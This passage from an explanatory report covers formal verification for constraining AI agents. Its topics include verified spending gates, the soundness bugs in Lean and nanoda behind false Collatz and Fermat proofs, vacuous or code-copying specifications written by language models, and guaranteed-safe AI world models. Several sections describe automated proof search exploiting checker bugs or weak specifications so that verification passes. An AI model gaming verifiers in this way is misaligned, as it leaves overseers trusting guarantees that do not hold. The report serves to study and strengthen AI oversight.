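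The theorem assumes that the processor matches the one in Zellic's development machine, that the kernel never refuses certain requests for memory, and that nothing outside interferes with the process. Because glibc adapts to the processor, the firm could lose such a guarantee by moving the same software to a new server. The theorem also holds if the program crashes or gets stuck during start-up, although it limits what the program may output before that.

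Anthropic and Theorem's result is much broader, but few people run these libraries on the platform it covers. Zellic chose a far more common platform and has released a research preview, with a framework it hopes to scale up. Its model covers only single-threaded programs with their libraries built in. Most Linux programs instead load their libraries at startup, which adds another piece of software to verify.

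### A false proof that passed two checkers

All these results depend on a proof checker. In Lean, the checker is a fairly small program called the kernel (unrelated to an operating-system kernel), and an error in it can let an invalid proof through. The much larger software that helps people and AI systems write proofs does not need to be trusted, because the kernel checks whatever it produces.

In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance, and Lean accepted it. The conjecture states that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the supposed disproof to a short proof of False, a contradiction from which anything can be proved, so the problem had nothing to do with Collatz.

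In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, de Moura (2026), who created Lean, traces the bug to a missing check in the kernel. To handle certain data types that contain themselves inside other types, the kernel generates an auxiliary type. Some arguments of the original could disappear in this step, and the kernel never checked them. De Moura describes this as a programming error, not a flaw in Lean's theory. Lean's front end makes the missing check, so someone writing Lean in the ordinary way would not have run into the bug. The false proof avoided that check because its definition went straight to the kernel.

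The false proof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, a separate checker for Lean proofs that Chris Bailey wrote in another programming language. Nanoda did check the arguments that Lean's kernel missed, but it had an unrelated bug, a missing check on a name elsewhere in the proof. The false proof exploited both bugs. Bailey's project had fixed nanoda's bug a week before Gopinathan reported Lean's. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but he can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda.

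Lean's developers proposed a fix within an hour of the report and later made the check stricter. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then helped them search the kernel with an AI system specialized in cybersecurity, which found more programming mistakes. The developers fixed those too, and nanoda had caught every one.

A second checker is therefore worth having, particularly against accidental errors, because two programmers working separately are unlikely to leave the same gap. But the checkers have to be written independently. Lean4lean, another checker, had the same bug as the official kernel because its code for handling these data types was ported from the official code. Users also need current versions, since an up-to-date nanoda would have rejected the Collatz proof.

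Using two proof checkers protects much less against deliberate or automated search than against occasional human mistakes. Suppose each checker wrongly accepts one flawed proof in a thousand, and their errors are independent. Only one flawed proof in a million would then pass both, but an AI system that tries millions of variations and stops when both checkers accept one could still find it. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because a search for anything that passes can find bugs in the checkers as well as real proofs. seL4's developers probably had human mistakes in mind when they judged an error in the prover to be unlikely, and that judgement may be less safe for proofs that AI systems produce under pressure to succeed.

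One suggestion was to restrict the programming features through which the false proof reached the kernel. De Moura rejects this because an attacker can bypass the front end in other ways, such as by writing Lean's compiled proof files directly, so the kernel itself has to reject bad definitions. Adding more checkers would not help with a misstated theorem or an inaccurate model of a processor, since every checker would start from the same mistaken statement.

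### Compiled code inside a proof

In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, published in September 2026, Marc Ilunga of the security firm Trail of Bits describes a separate error in Lean that allowed a very short "proof" of the theorem, which took mathematicians more than 350 years to prove (Ilunga, 2026). Lean can evaluate an expression by following its logical definition or, more quickly, by running compiled code. For one string function, given an extreme input, the definition gave an empty string but the compiled code returned the whole original string. A proof that used both methods could show that an empty string equals a non-empty one, and Fermat's theorem follows from that contradiction.

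The kernel was not at fault in this case. When a proof relies on compiled code in this way, Lean adds an axiom that the compiled result is correct, which makes the compiler part of the trusted base. Lean's developers fixed the disagreement within five days, but others like it may exist. A user can protect against them by having Lean list the axioms a theorem depends on, since the list will include the extra one. If the firm buys a verified gate, it should ask for this list along with the proof.

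Moon and Varshney's proofs about agent frameworks depend on Dafny, which has a larger trusted part. Dafny translates a program and its specification into logical formulas and passes them to Z3, an automatic solver, so an error in the translation or the solver could make Dafny accept a false claim. The inconsistent background axioms that Tomb and Joshi found in Dafny were an error of this general kind. seL4's developers also use Z3 in the step from C code to binary, and rate the assurance it provides below that of Isabelle/HOL.

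### Verifying more of the stack

Many of these assumptions concern software, and in principle engineers can replace them with proofs. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) does much of this for xv6, a small Unix-like kernel used for teaching. It proves that every possible run of the compiled kernel's exact bytes, on a detailed model of an eight-core RISC-V computer, preserves the kernel's invariants, the conditions that must always be true of its internal state. The model includes interrupts, a disk controller with DMA, and power failures at any moment.

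The result removes several items that are still on seL4's list:

| Assumption | seL4 | xv6 (Kaashoek and Zeldovich) |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler and linker | Not needed on some processor families | Not needed |
| Assembly code | Assumed correct | Proved |
| Boot code | Assumed correct | Proved |
| TLB management | Assumed correct | Proved, for a modelled TLB |
| DMA | Devices absent or well behaved | Disk controller behaves as modelled |
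| Leaks between programs | Proof excludes timing channels | No proof yet |
| Proof checker | Isabelle/HOL, and other tools for the binary | Rocq |

This doesn't make xv6 the safer kernel overall, since seL4 has confidentiality proofs that xv6 lacks. But the xv6 theorem does apply to agents that write and run their own software, where safety depends mostly on a sandbox. Kaashoek and Zeldovich prove that arbitrary, unverified programs cannot corrupt the kernel's memory. In xv6's sandbox, such a program also can't modify files except through access it inherited when it started, though it can still print anything to the console.

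The theorem is a safety property, so a computer that never printed anything would also satisfy it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich point out that running xv6 and typing a command is enough to see that it produces output. A verified gate needs a similar test, because a gate that refused every payment would keep the firm within its limit but be useless.

Removing assumptions about software makes a proof depend more on its model of the machine. Kaashoek and Zeldovich took their processor model from RISC-V International, which maintains the standard, and added their own models of the memory and devices. Their theorem doesn't cover a chip that reorders writes to memory more freely than their model allows. While working on the proof, they found 11 bugs in xv6, as well as one in the standard processor model and one in the tool that translates it into Lean. Others rely on the same components. The Ethereum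 Foundation, for example, lists the RISC-V model and its translation into Lean among the trusted components of one of its verification projects.

Leip argues that people only have to examine a trusted model of this sort once before using it for many programs. This is a good reason to share models, and the more projects use one, the more likely someone is to notice a mistake. But until someone does, the mistake could undermine all of those projects, so they are not independent evidence that the model is right.

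Engineers could also prove that a chip's design implements the processor model. They would still have to assume that the factory built the chip as designed and that it has not been damaged since. seL4's developers acknowledge that proof alone cannot remove assumptions about physical objects.

Proof checkers have a similar limit. The lean4lean project aims to prove that Lean's kernel correctly implements Lean's theory. Its proof of consistency does not yet cover the data types involved in the Collatz case, and de Moura says that completing this part would have exposed the bug. But some program has to check that proof too, and someone has to accept its axioms. A complete proof would still let users trust a short description of the rules instead of a long program that applies them.

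How much software can be verified in practice depends on the effort required. The xv6 work took 102 days, including the time to build the framework, and produced about 1.6 million lines of proof for 6,657 lines of C and assembly code. AI agents helped write the proofs and many of the intermediate specifications. Kaashoek and Zeldovich still had to design the overall approach, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper. Linux, which runs most servers, has tens of millions of lines, many of them in drivers. Even if the effort per line keeps falling, verifying all of Linux would be a much larger project.

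For now, the firm could run its gate on a small verified system and leave the agent on an ordinary one. It would then make sense to focus on the code that connects the gate to the ledger and the bank, since Fonseca and colleagues found most of their bugs in this kind of code. The firm would still have to assume that the bank's own computers work correctly, because it can neither inspect nor verify them.

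## How can a correct proof be about the wrong specification?

Even if the firm verified its gate, kernel and compiler, the proof would show only that they meet the written specification, which might not express what the owner wanted. A proof checker can't detect that mismatch, because it only checks a proof against a formal statement. Language models increasingly write both, so it is possible that no person has read either closely.

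### A proof of the wrong Goldbach conjecture

Goldbach's conjecture states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) deliberately wrote a misleading version of the conjecture in Lean to see whether a proof of that version would pass. The intended claim was that every even number of at least 6 is the sum of two odd primes.

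In Lean, subtraction on natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) stops at zero. If ∸ stands for this operation, then *a* ∸ *b* = max(*a* − *b*, 0), so 20 ∸ 6 is 14 but 6 ∸ 20 is 0. Karazoupis replaced the equation with a requirement that a difference be zero, which amounts to

(*p* + *q*) ∸ *n* = 0.

This would mean the same as *p* + *q* = *n* with ordinary subtraction, but with Lean's subtraction it is true whenever *p* + *q* is at most *n*. The primes 3 and 3 therefore work for every target, because their sum is 6 and every target is at least 6.

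The proof gives the pair (3, 3) every time. Karazoupis submitted it to Comparator Live, a tool for validating Lean proofs, and all six of its kernel checks accepted it. This result was correct because the formal statement is true, but that statement isn't Goldbach's conjecture. In an exact-arithmetic check of 999,998 even targets, the pair had the correct sum only for 6. An up-to-date second checker would have rejected the false proof in the Collatz case, but more checkers would not have helped here because the proof is valid.

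Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, gives an example of the opposite mistake. It states Fermat's Last Theorem for all natural numbers, which in Lean include 0. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the statement is false, and Lean will not accept any proof of it. Trying to prove a theorem usually exposes a mistake that makes the statement false, because nobody can finish the proof, but it doesn't expose a mistake that makes the statement easier to prove. An AI system searching for any proof will find a proof of the easier statement sooner.

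### Four kinds of fault

A vacuous specification rules nothing out. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a language model that had to formalize a deliberately wrong step of algebra, from 3ˣ = 5 to 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the right answer is 45). The model declared *x* to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the condition is never met and the wrong step becomes provable. A specification can also be vacuous because its conclusion is true whatever the program does. Suppose the firm defines the remaining budget as 1,000 ∸ T, where T is the day's spending, and proves that this never drops below zero. The operation ∸ always gives a natural number, and no natural number is below zero, so the proof would hold even if the agent had spent a million pounds.

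Other specifications restate the implementation. If the gate's code drops the pence from each payment, someone who works out the specification from the code might write that every payment raises the ledger by its whole pounds, and the proof would succeed despite the mistake. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, tested for this with 903 faulty programs that people had submitted to programming contests. They gave three language models the contest's instructions and the faulty code, without mentioning the fault. A faithful specification should make verification fail. The models wrote 1,730 specifications that the verifier could parse, and verification succeeded with 185 of them. The researchers classified 111 of those as following the faulty code and 74 as too weak to expose the fault.

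Copying the code into the specification is tempting even when the code is right, because it makes the proof easier. In one example, the instructions define a growing diamond of cells step by step, and the code uses the formula 2*n*(*n* − 1) + 1. A model that saw only the code copied the formula into its specification, and the proof was immediate. When the model also saw the instructions, it wrote a step-by-step definition, which was arguably more faithful, but the verifier couldn't prove it equivalent to the formula. Judging specifications by whether the proof succeeds therefore encourages copying.

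A specification is too weak when it states only some of the properties a program should have. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sorting program whose specification requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list meets it. In an example from *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a function should return a shortest list from a collection, but its specification constrains only the length of the result. Given the lists [1, 2] and [3], the function could return [9] and still meet the specification. The Goldbach statement is too weak in the same way.

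The hardest fault to find is an omission, where the specification leaves out something that matters. Someone who compares a weak specification with the written requirement can notice that it falls short, but an omission may be in the requirement as well. The firm's 1,000-pound limit matches the owner's instruction, but neither restricts who gets the money, so an agent that pays 1,000 pounds a day to a fraudulent supplier complies with both.

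### How language models specified PocketFlow

Moon and Varshney used language models to write the specification of PocketFlow, the small agent framework they verified, and tried to prevent some of these faults. The step that writes the safety properties receives a description of the interface and a template with fields for things such as the files an agent has read, but it doesn't receive the code. A later step uses the code to build the formal model of the framework, but it can't change the properties.

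They argue that this barrier rules out properties that restate the code, because once the interface description, the template and the language model's weights are fixed, the properties contain no further information about the implementation. This is a good argument about what reaches the model through its prompt, but it is less conclusive about what the model memorized, because PocketFlow is open source and its code may have been in the model's training data.

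Each specification also had to pass three tests before the final proof attempt:

- **Resolution.** Dafny must be able to parse and type-check the files within 30 seconds.
- **Vacuity.** The pipeline reduces the proof's inductive invariant, the condition that the proof carries from one step to the next, to a bare minimum and empties the supporting lemmas. Dafny must then reject the proof. If it accepts, the specification was demanding too little.
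- **Discrimination.** A language model inserts a plausible modelling error into the proof file, and again Dafny must reject the result.

Moon and Varshney ran the pipeline on two agents, each with and without the barrier. All four runs passed all three tests, but a safety clause was vacuous in one of the runs without the barrier.

This happened with the agent that retrieves documents, whose data did not match the fields in the template. The language model had access to the code, detected the mismatch, and never wrote to one of the template's fields. The clause about that field was then true because the field was always empty. For example, if a list of file reads is always empty, the claim that every entry in it is inside the workspace folder is true whatever the agent actually reads.

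The vacuity and discrimination tests missed this because both alter the part of the proof that shows the framework following its protocol, and the safety clauses are derived afterwards. When the pipeline altered that part, Dafny rejected the proof because of the alteration, and the specification passed the tests. A clause about an empty list is true with or without the alteration, so it had no effect on the result. The tests can show that a specification as a whole requires something, but not that each clause does.

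Moon and Varshney propose a further check that, for each safety clause, the system can reach a state where the clause has something to apply to. The firm could check its spending limit this way by showing a run in which the ledger contains at least one payment.

The barrier helped with the retrieval agent, though not against the fault it was designed to prevent. A model that couldn't see the code had to describe the agent's data using the template's field names, so the clause had something to apply to. Someone still has to check that each renamed field stands for the right thing. Hiding the code made little difference with the file-reading agent, which fitted the template. The specification written without the barrier contained a few traces of the code, such as comments citing source lines, but did not merely restate it. Four runs are too few to tell how often the barrier would matter.

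### Required and permitted behaviour

Gopinath proposes a specification with two sides, which can rule out a useless gate that refuses every payment. Let a behaviour be a sequence of events, such as a request followed by a payment. *L*ₘᵢₙ is the set of behaviours the system must be capable of, *L*ₛᵧₛₜₑₘ the set it can actually produce, and *L*ₘₐₓ the set it is permitted to produce. The specification is then

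*L*ₘᵢₙ ⊆ *L*ₛᵧₛₜₑₘ ⊆ *L*ₘₐₓ

where ⊆ means "is contained in".

The gate that refuses everything satisfies the upper half, *L*ₛᵧₛₜₑₘ ⊆ *L*ₘₐₓ, because refusing is always permitted. The containment theorem for agent frameworks also establishes only the upper half, so it doesn't show that a framework is useful. To rule out universal refusal, the firm could include an ordinary purchase in *L*ₘᵢₙ, such as one where the ledger shows 500 pounds, the model requests 80 pounds for paper, and the payment goes through. A gate that refuses everything can't produce this behaviour, so it fails the lower half.

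Writing down both the required and the permitted behaviour can also reveal a conflict between them. If the owner requires the agent to be able to pay 1,200 pounds for an emergency repair but permits it to spend at most 1,000 pounds a day, then *L*ₘᵢₙ is not contained in *L*ₘₐₓ and no program can meet the specification. Discovering this before anyone attempts a proof saves a lot of work.

The lower half is still fairly modest. It requires only that a behaviour be possible, so a gate that sometimes approved the paper order and sometimes refused it, for no reason, would pass. Guaranteeing payment whenever the request is within the limit also requires a progress condition and assumptions about the bank's connection. Gopinath also points out that required behaviours have to distinguish the system's choices from events it can't ensure. The firm can require the gate to pay for toner when the model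 asks, but if the proof lets the model do anything, the firm can't prove that the model will ask.

### What the supervisor signed for

The upper half can also permit more than the people in charge would accept. In Gopinath's example, two agents shared a budget of 10, but their supervisor would sign for at most 5. The supervisor signed for the first agent's 2 and let the second agent act alone. When the second agent spent 6, the coordinating software checked only that the total of 8 was within 10 and did not require the supervisor's approval. The supervisor later withdrew the permission, but the signed record still showed 2.

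No component broke a rule. Whether the specification was wrong depends on what the supervisor meant by letting the second agent act alone. If the point was to let it use the whole team budget, 8 is fine. If the supervisor wanted it to make only decisions they would have approved, the limit on independent spending should have been 5, and the system would have refused the second purchase. The rules mention the supervisor's threshold of 5 only when a signature is needed, so they don't show which the supervisor intended. Gopinath advises that anyone relying on the signed record should be able to see that it covers an earlier commitment and not the current total.

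### When proofs become cheap

Tolmach and Klaus, of the company Runtime Verification, argue that AI has moved the bottleneck from constructing proofs to choosing specifications, models and assumptions. Their example is a queue that several threads share. Before proving anything, an engineer has to make choices that a prover can't, such as whether the important property is memory safety, first-in-first-out order or something else, and whether to assume memory allocation can fail. Their company sells this kind of expertise, but academics have reached a similar view. *Intent Formalization* (2026) describes turning people's intentions into checkable specifications as a "grand challenge" for reliable coding.

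Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, adds a social reason for concern. When verification took experts years, their reputations and peer review gave readers some protection against trivial theorems. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of "formally verified software" by about a thousand, far more than reviewers can handle. He would like people to stop using the phrase and name a program's verified properties instead.

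Recent measurements support the worry, though their estimates of its size differ. In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) asked language models to write specifications for 581 programming problems in Verus, a verifier for Rust programs. The best model's specifications passed every test for 77.8% of the problems, and those of other leading models did so for 51.1% to 57.8%. These results were published in May 2026, so newer models may well do better. Tolmach and Klaus cite another study in which 89.5% of an agent's Lean statements of graduate-level mathematics compiled, but only 60.5% were faithful. Wang, Chen and colleagues judged that models wrote faithful specifications for about a quarter of the faulty contest programs. This is probably an underestimate, because they had switched off the models' extended reasoning and, for one model, couldn't classify about two fifths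 of the specifications that parsed.

*VerusEval* reports that only 42.3% of specifications with an accepted proof passed three further checks, for triviality, for agreement with examples, and for equivalence to a reference specification. Some of the other 57.7% may still be correct, because a specification fails the last check whenever Verus can't prove the equivalence, and the proof may just be hard. In most of these failures, the unproved part suggested that the generated specification accepted more inputs, or guaranteed more about outputs, than the reference did. Some references were also faulty. Reviewers found likely defects in 36 of the 61 that looked suspicious, and when they repaired one of these, 10 of the 11 specifications that had disagreed with it turned out to be equivalent. Failing on examples is better evidence of a real fault, and 23.6% of the specifications with accepted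 proofs did so.

### Checking the specification

Engineers can test specifications much as they test programs. In a mutation test, they deliberately break the program and check whether it still meets the specification. If the firm raised the gate's limit from 1,000 to 10,000 pounds and the proof still succeeded, the specification would not be restricting what the firm thinks it is. This would expose the empty claim that the remaining budget never drops below zero. But the test can't reveal an omission unless someone thinks of a mutation that involves it. PocketFlow's tests suggest that engineers should mutate the behaviour each clause is supposed to restrict, as well as the proof around it.

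A second approach is to use independent writers. In claimcheck, one language model translates the specification into plain English without access to the original requirement, and another compares the translation with the requirement. This separation should help because a model that has just read "sort a list" tends to interpret the next specification as sorting. Amster and colleagues tested the method across four formal languages, scoring it by the average of its success rates at accepting faithful specifications and catching faulty ones. It scored between 87.9% and 93.1%, while a single model given the same list of things to look for scored between 83.0% and 88.9%. Giving the translator the requirement lowered the method's score by up to 3 points.

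The improvement came mostly from fewer false alarms. The two-step method caught fewer of the faulty Lean statements (88.4% compared with 95.9%). In a variant where the judge also saw the specification, the advantage disappeared with the strongest judge tested. Most of the faults were mechanical edits, such as a changed constant or an added "not", which may be easier to catch than the faults people worry about. Independent readers also can't find what is missing from the requirement itself.

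Human review can catch gross mismatches. OpenAI released Lean code with about 290 mathematics papers in 2026, and the Xena blog reports that for around 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that the code compiled might have assumed so. Review becomes much harder when the statement depends on many definitions. A recent Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about the building blocks of symmetry, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The blog's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions for the most exotic groups, and considered the proof itself the strongest evidence that they were right. The existence of a proof is good evidence that the statement isn't accidentally false, but weaker evidence that it isn't too easy to prove, as the Goldbach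 case shows.

The firm's limit is easier to review because it is one line long and depends on a handful of definitions. The reviewer would still have to know that subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero.

Reviewers can check a specification more easily by running it on examples. Agarwal and colleagues turned specifications into programs that accept or reject particular inputs and outputs, then ran these programs on the contests' official tests and on "hacks", inputs that competitors wrote to break one another's solutions. The hacks exposed faults that the official tests had missed, and measured success fell as the number of tests grew, so a specification that passes a few examples may still be wrong. A language model acting as judge missed 26% of the faults this method found.

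Examples can also go directly into the verifier. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026) adds assertions that should fail, and prompts the language model to try again if Dafny proves one of them. In one case, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a condition that wrongly allowed results below −1. Dafny verified the program against that condition, and only the examples revealed the problem.

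The firm's owner could check the specification with examples, without learning any formal language. If the agent has already spent 900 pounds, should the gate release another 80? Should it release another 150? What if the agent spends 1,000 pounds at five to midnight and asks for another 1,000 at five past? The first two questions test whether the specification matches the limit. The owner may never have considered the third, and would have to decide what they want before anyone could write it down.

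## What must be assumed about the world the system acts in?

The firm's spending limit applies to payments, which the gate can count and block. But much of what people want from an AI system happens after it acts, such as a delivery arriving or a power grid staying up. To prove anything about these outcomes, an engineer needs an environment model that covers the system's effects on the outside world.

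*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes such models as a basis for making advanced AI safe. It uses the name "guaranteed safe AI" for approaches that combine three components. The environment model, or world model, describes the possible effects of each action. The safety specification defines which of those effects are acceptable. The verifier works out how well the AI system meets the specification in the model. The result is a quantitative guarantee, which may be a proof that no violation can happen or an upper bound on the probability of one.

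In the formal version, the model takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. It returns a set because often nobody knows the right probabilities. The specification gives each combination of AI system and model a number from 0 to 1, such as the probability that nobody gets hurt. The verifier calculates or estimates this number, and the system qualifies if the result is in a permitted range. Dalrymple and colleagues think society should ideally decide through collective deliberation what risks to accept.

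The definition also requires the model to cover every future effect of the system and its environment that matters to the specification, and to overapproximate those effects where feasible. This is a demanding requirement. If the specification is that nobody gets hurt, the model must include battery fires in the warehouse, or the guarantee won't cover them.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that modelling the world may be easier than understanding the AI. The rules of chess, for example, are simpler than a program that plays chess well. But most of the world lacks a complete rulebook like the one for chess.

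### Allowing for any wind

Suppose the firm's AI agent also plans deliveries by drone. The drone flies at 15 metres per second relative to the air, and its battery lasts 600 seconds. The specification requires that the drone always reach its destination before the battery runs out.

Nobody can predict the wind exactly, so the environment model allows any wind speed up to a bound of *W* metres per second, from any direction, changing at any moment. The drone is slowest when it flies straight into a wind of speed *W*, and even then it advances at 15 − *W* metres per second. A flight of *d* metres therefore takes at most *d* / (15 − *W*) seconds, and the drone provably arrives in time if

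*d* ≤ 600 × (15 − *W*).

This model overapproximates the wind, meaning it allows everything the real wind can do and more. If *R* is the set of wind patterns that can occur and *M* is the set the model allows, then *R* ⊆ *M*. A drone that arrives in time under every pattern in *M* therefore also does so under every pattern in *R*. This means the model can be very vague and still support a true guarantee. A forecast of exactly 3 metres per second is much more precise but will almost always be wrong.

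The difficulty is choosing *W*. With a bound of 5 metres per second, the agent can prove that flights of up to 6,000 metres are safe. With a bound of 10, the limit falls to 3,000 metres, and with 14 it falls to 600. Under the bound of 10, a customer 5 kilometres away gets no deliveries, even if nearly all flights there would have succeeded. The bound of 5 permits those flights, but the real wind may exceed it. Against a steady headwind of 8 metres per second, a 6,000-metre flight takes 857 seconds, and the battery runs out after 600. The proof is still valid in that case, because it covers only the winds in *M*, which did not include one that strong.

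An engineer can also bound a probability. Suppose weather records show that the chance of wind above 5 metres per second is at most 1% on each flight, whatever happened on earlier ones. A single 6,000-metre flight then succeeds with probability at least 0.99, and *n* flights all succeed with probability at least 0.99ⁿ, which is about 90% for 10 flights and 37% for 100. Dalrymple and colleagues give the same formula, (1 − ε)ⁿ, for a model that may be wrong with probability ε at each step. If the records support the 1% bound only for each flight on its own, and not given what happened on earlier flights, the guaranteed probability that all *n* succeed is 1 − 0.01*n*, which reaches zero at 100 flights.

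### What an environment model assumes

Some of the assumptions about the drone and its surroundings are about physical dynamics, including its speed, its battery life and the strength of the wind. Engineers can support these with established physics and measurements, then add a margin, for instance by planning for 500 seconds of battery life instead of 600. Dalrymple and colleagues consider, as their most ambitious option, models that are formally verified against the basic laws of physics. They acknowledge that even perfect knowledge of physics could not alone show whether a molecule is toxic to humans, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells that people have to observe.

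The drone's software acts on sensor readings, so a proof about it needs an assumption about how far a reading can be from the truth. If the battery gauge can overstate the remaining time by 60 seconds, the planner has to subtract 60 seconds from every reading. Calibrating the sensor supports this assumption. Adding a second sensor does too, but as with proof checkers, it helps most if the two fail independently. Fog impairs two identical cameras at the same time, which is a reason to combine a camera with radar. Someone might also tamper with a sensor. One proposal is to build sensors that provably detect tampering and then erase their cryptographic keys, so that they can no longer pass as genuine.

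The drone shares its environment with other software and agents. The firm could assume that other companies' drones follow the traffic rules, and support this with certification or contracts. It could also assume much less, such as only that no other drone flies faster than some physical limit. This is the same idea as letting the learned model request any action. It protects against hostile drones as well as faulty ones, but it requires larger gaps between aircraft. A similar limit is harder to find for agents that trade or negotiate online, because they can change strategy quickly and may adapt to what the firm's agent does.

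People are harder to model than drones. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both highly accurate and understandable, and they note that such a model would itself be a form of general AI. They suggest listing a set of things that a person might do, without assigning probabilities, and having the verifier check every one. Suppose the drone takes 5 seconds to land and can't stop once it has begun. Nobody runs faster than 13 metres per second, so a landing is provably safe if the nearest person is more than 65 metres away. This bound is reliable, but it rules out landing on most streets. Assuming that people move at no more than 2 metres per second reduces the distance to a little over 10 metres, but the guarantee no longer holds if a child runs after the drone. The firm might do better to fence off the landing area and assume that the fence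 keeps people out, instead of assuming a limit on how fast they move.

No comparable limit applies to how people respond to words. Trials can show how most readers react to an agent's advice, but they don't rule out a different reaction from the next reader. If a model allowed for every possible reaction, almost no message would be provably harmless.

Every environment model also assumes that some things stay constant. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that has done well in road tests. If other drivers get used to such cars and start driving more aggressively around them, the test results may no longer apply. The car's deployment has then changed the conditions it was tested in, which Dalrymple and colleagues expect to happen often with powerful AI. The firm can support its assumptions by retesting the battery every month, giving the environment model an expiry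 date, and checking during flights that the wind stays within the assumed range.

### Can anyone model enough of the world?

Tegmark and Omohundro, two of the proposal's co-authors, had made stronger claims in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), subtitled "the only path to controllable AGI". They want proofs to extend down to the physical hardware. Dalrymple and colleagues take several examples from Tegmark and Omohundro's work, such as DNA synthesizers that provably cannot make certain pathogens and AI chips that provably work only in a permitted area.

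Critics reply that nobody has a proof of this strength for any machine acting in the physical world, although one would be extremely valuable. When engineers apply formal methods to a spacecraft or a self-driving car, they prove properties of its software, not that the spacecraft will land safely or the car will avoid a crash. The critics find such a proof especially implausible for DNA synthesis. They argue that predicting whether a new virus would harm people would require simulating years of a human body's functioning, starting from detailed data about its state, and that biologists are nowhere near able to do this.

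Defenders of the proposal answer that the simulation is unnecessary. A synthesizer could make only sequences on a list approved by biosafety experts. Proving that it does so requires a model of the machine and its software, but not of the human body. This answers the objection about simulation well, but the people who write the list must still judge which sequences are safe, much as the firm must still choose the approved suppliers for the purchasing agent's gate.

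Another suggestion is to overapproximate the biology. To show that a virus can't infect people, a verifier could check whether any of its proteins could help it enter a human cell, and reject the sequence unless it can rule this out. The defenders accept that this would also block some useful gene therapies. The approach is more realistic than simulating a body, but it covers only one route to harm. A sequence might instead code for a toxin or a virus that destroys crops.

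The critics' objection is therefore strongest against a more ambitious example in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, in which an AI agent verifies that a sequence's risk of harmful applications is below a conservative bound. This would require an environment model that relates molecular structure to disease in general, which nobody has. An approved list can't replace such a model, because the list is meant to avoid the need to predict the effects of new sequences.

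The defenders give four answers to broader questions about feasibility. They would start with narrow domains that scientists understand well, such as power grids and supply chains. They would use conservative models, which need to be true but not precise. They would verify behaviour over short periods. They would also check the model against observations while the system runs, and switch to a simpler controller if the two disagree.

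Limiting a guarantee to a short period makes the modelling easier, since a guarantee for a ten-minute drone flight needs a bound on only ten minutes of wind. But the risk accumulates over repeated flights, as in the calculation above. Limiting the period therefore helps most when someone checks the conditions before each renewal. It helps less with slow harms, such as a treatment whose side effects take years to appear.

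The guarantee holds only if the model is accurate, and the runtime checks provide evidence about whether it still is. Some critics argue that a real guarantee would make these checks pointless. This objection seems mistaken because the guarantee is conditional, but it is fair to complain that "guaranteed safe" suggests something stronger.

The critics' better reply is that the four answers cover only closed, well-understood domains. Defenders argue that very capable general AI makes guarantees necessary, but their argument that guarantees are feasible is about power grids. They largely concede this limit and don't expect the approach to produce safe chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended to specify. They argue instead that the benefits of many narrow guarantees would accumulate, and that verified infrastructure would reduce the damage other AI systems could do. That may well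 be true, but it doesn't show that the general systems themselves would be safe.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that every approach to AI safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that an environment model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but it doesn't show that they will be strong enough to prove anything useful. They further argue that an AI system can only be a serious danger if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, in which case an accurate model of the world must be possible. This is less convincing, because a planner only needs to predict the results of the plan it chooses, and it can choose one with predictable results, while a guarantee has to cover everything that might happen under any action the verifier permits. The planner's knowledge may also be stored in a neural network that nobody can audit.

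Defenders and critics still disagree about how much valuable work lies between a closed computer system and an open conversation, and how quickly AI will extend formal modelling to that work. The defenders predicted that AI would make proofs much easier to produce, and it has, as the proofs for 123 libraries and the xv6 kernel show. AI can also draft environment models and look for cases those models miss. But a proof checker can't verify that the wind never exceeds 5 metres per second, so progress in theorem proving doesn't settle the critics' main point.

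### Safeguarded AI

Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), is probably the largest attempt to put the proposal into practice. It began in mid-2024 under Dalrymple and is due to end in late 2027. Ammann, the current director, explains in *Safeguarded AI* (2026) that the original plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical domains under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through "gatekeepers", which verify its outputs first.

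ARIA's *Funded projects* lists 22 projects on theory. Together they aim to define languages in which people, and later AI systems, can write environment models, specifications and proof certificates. The work includes ways to represent different sources of uncertainty, such as a wind speed with a known upper bound but no known probabilities. By September 2026, ARIA had marked at least seven of them as closed.

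ARIA also funded early work on applications, including a project on pharmaceutical supply chains led by the start-up HASH and featured on ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. The team interviewed more than 80 people who work in these supply chains, built a library of mathematical models of their processes, and identified promising uses for the approach. It is now working with industrial partners to build and test AI systems. The interviews suggest that much of the work of modelling even a fairly narrow domain is finding out what people in it do.

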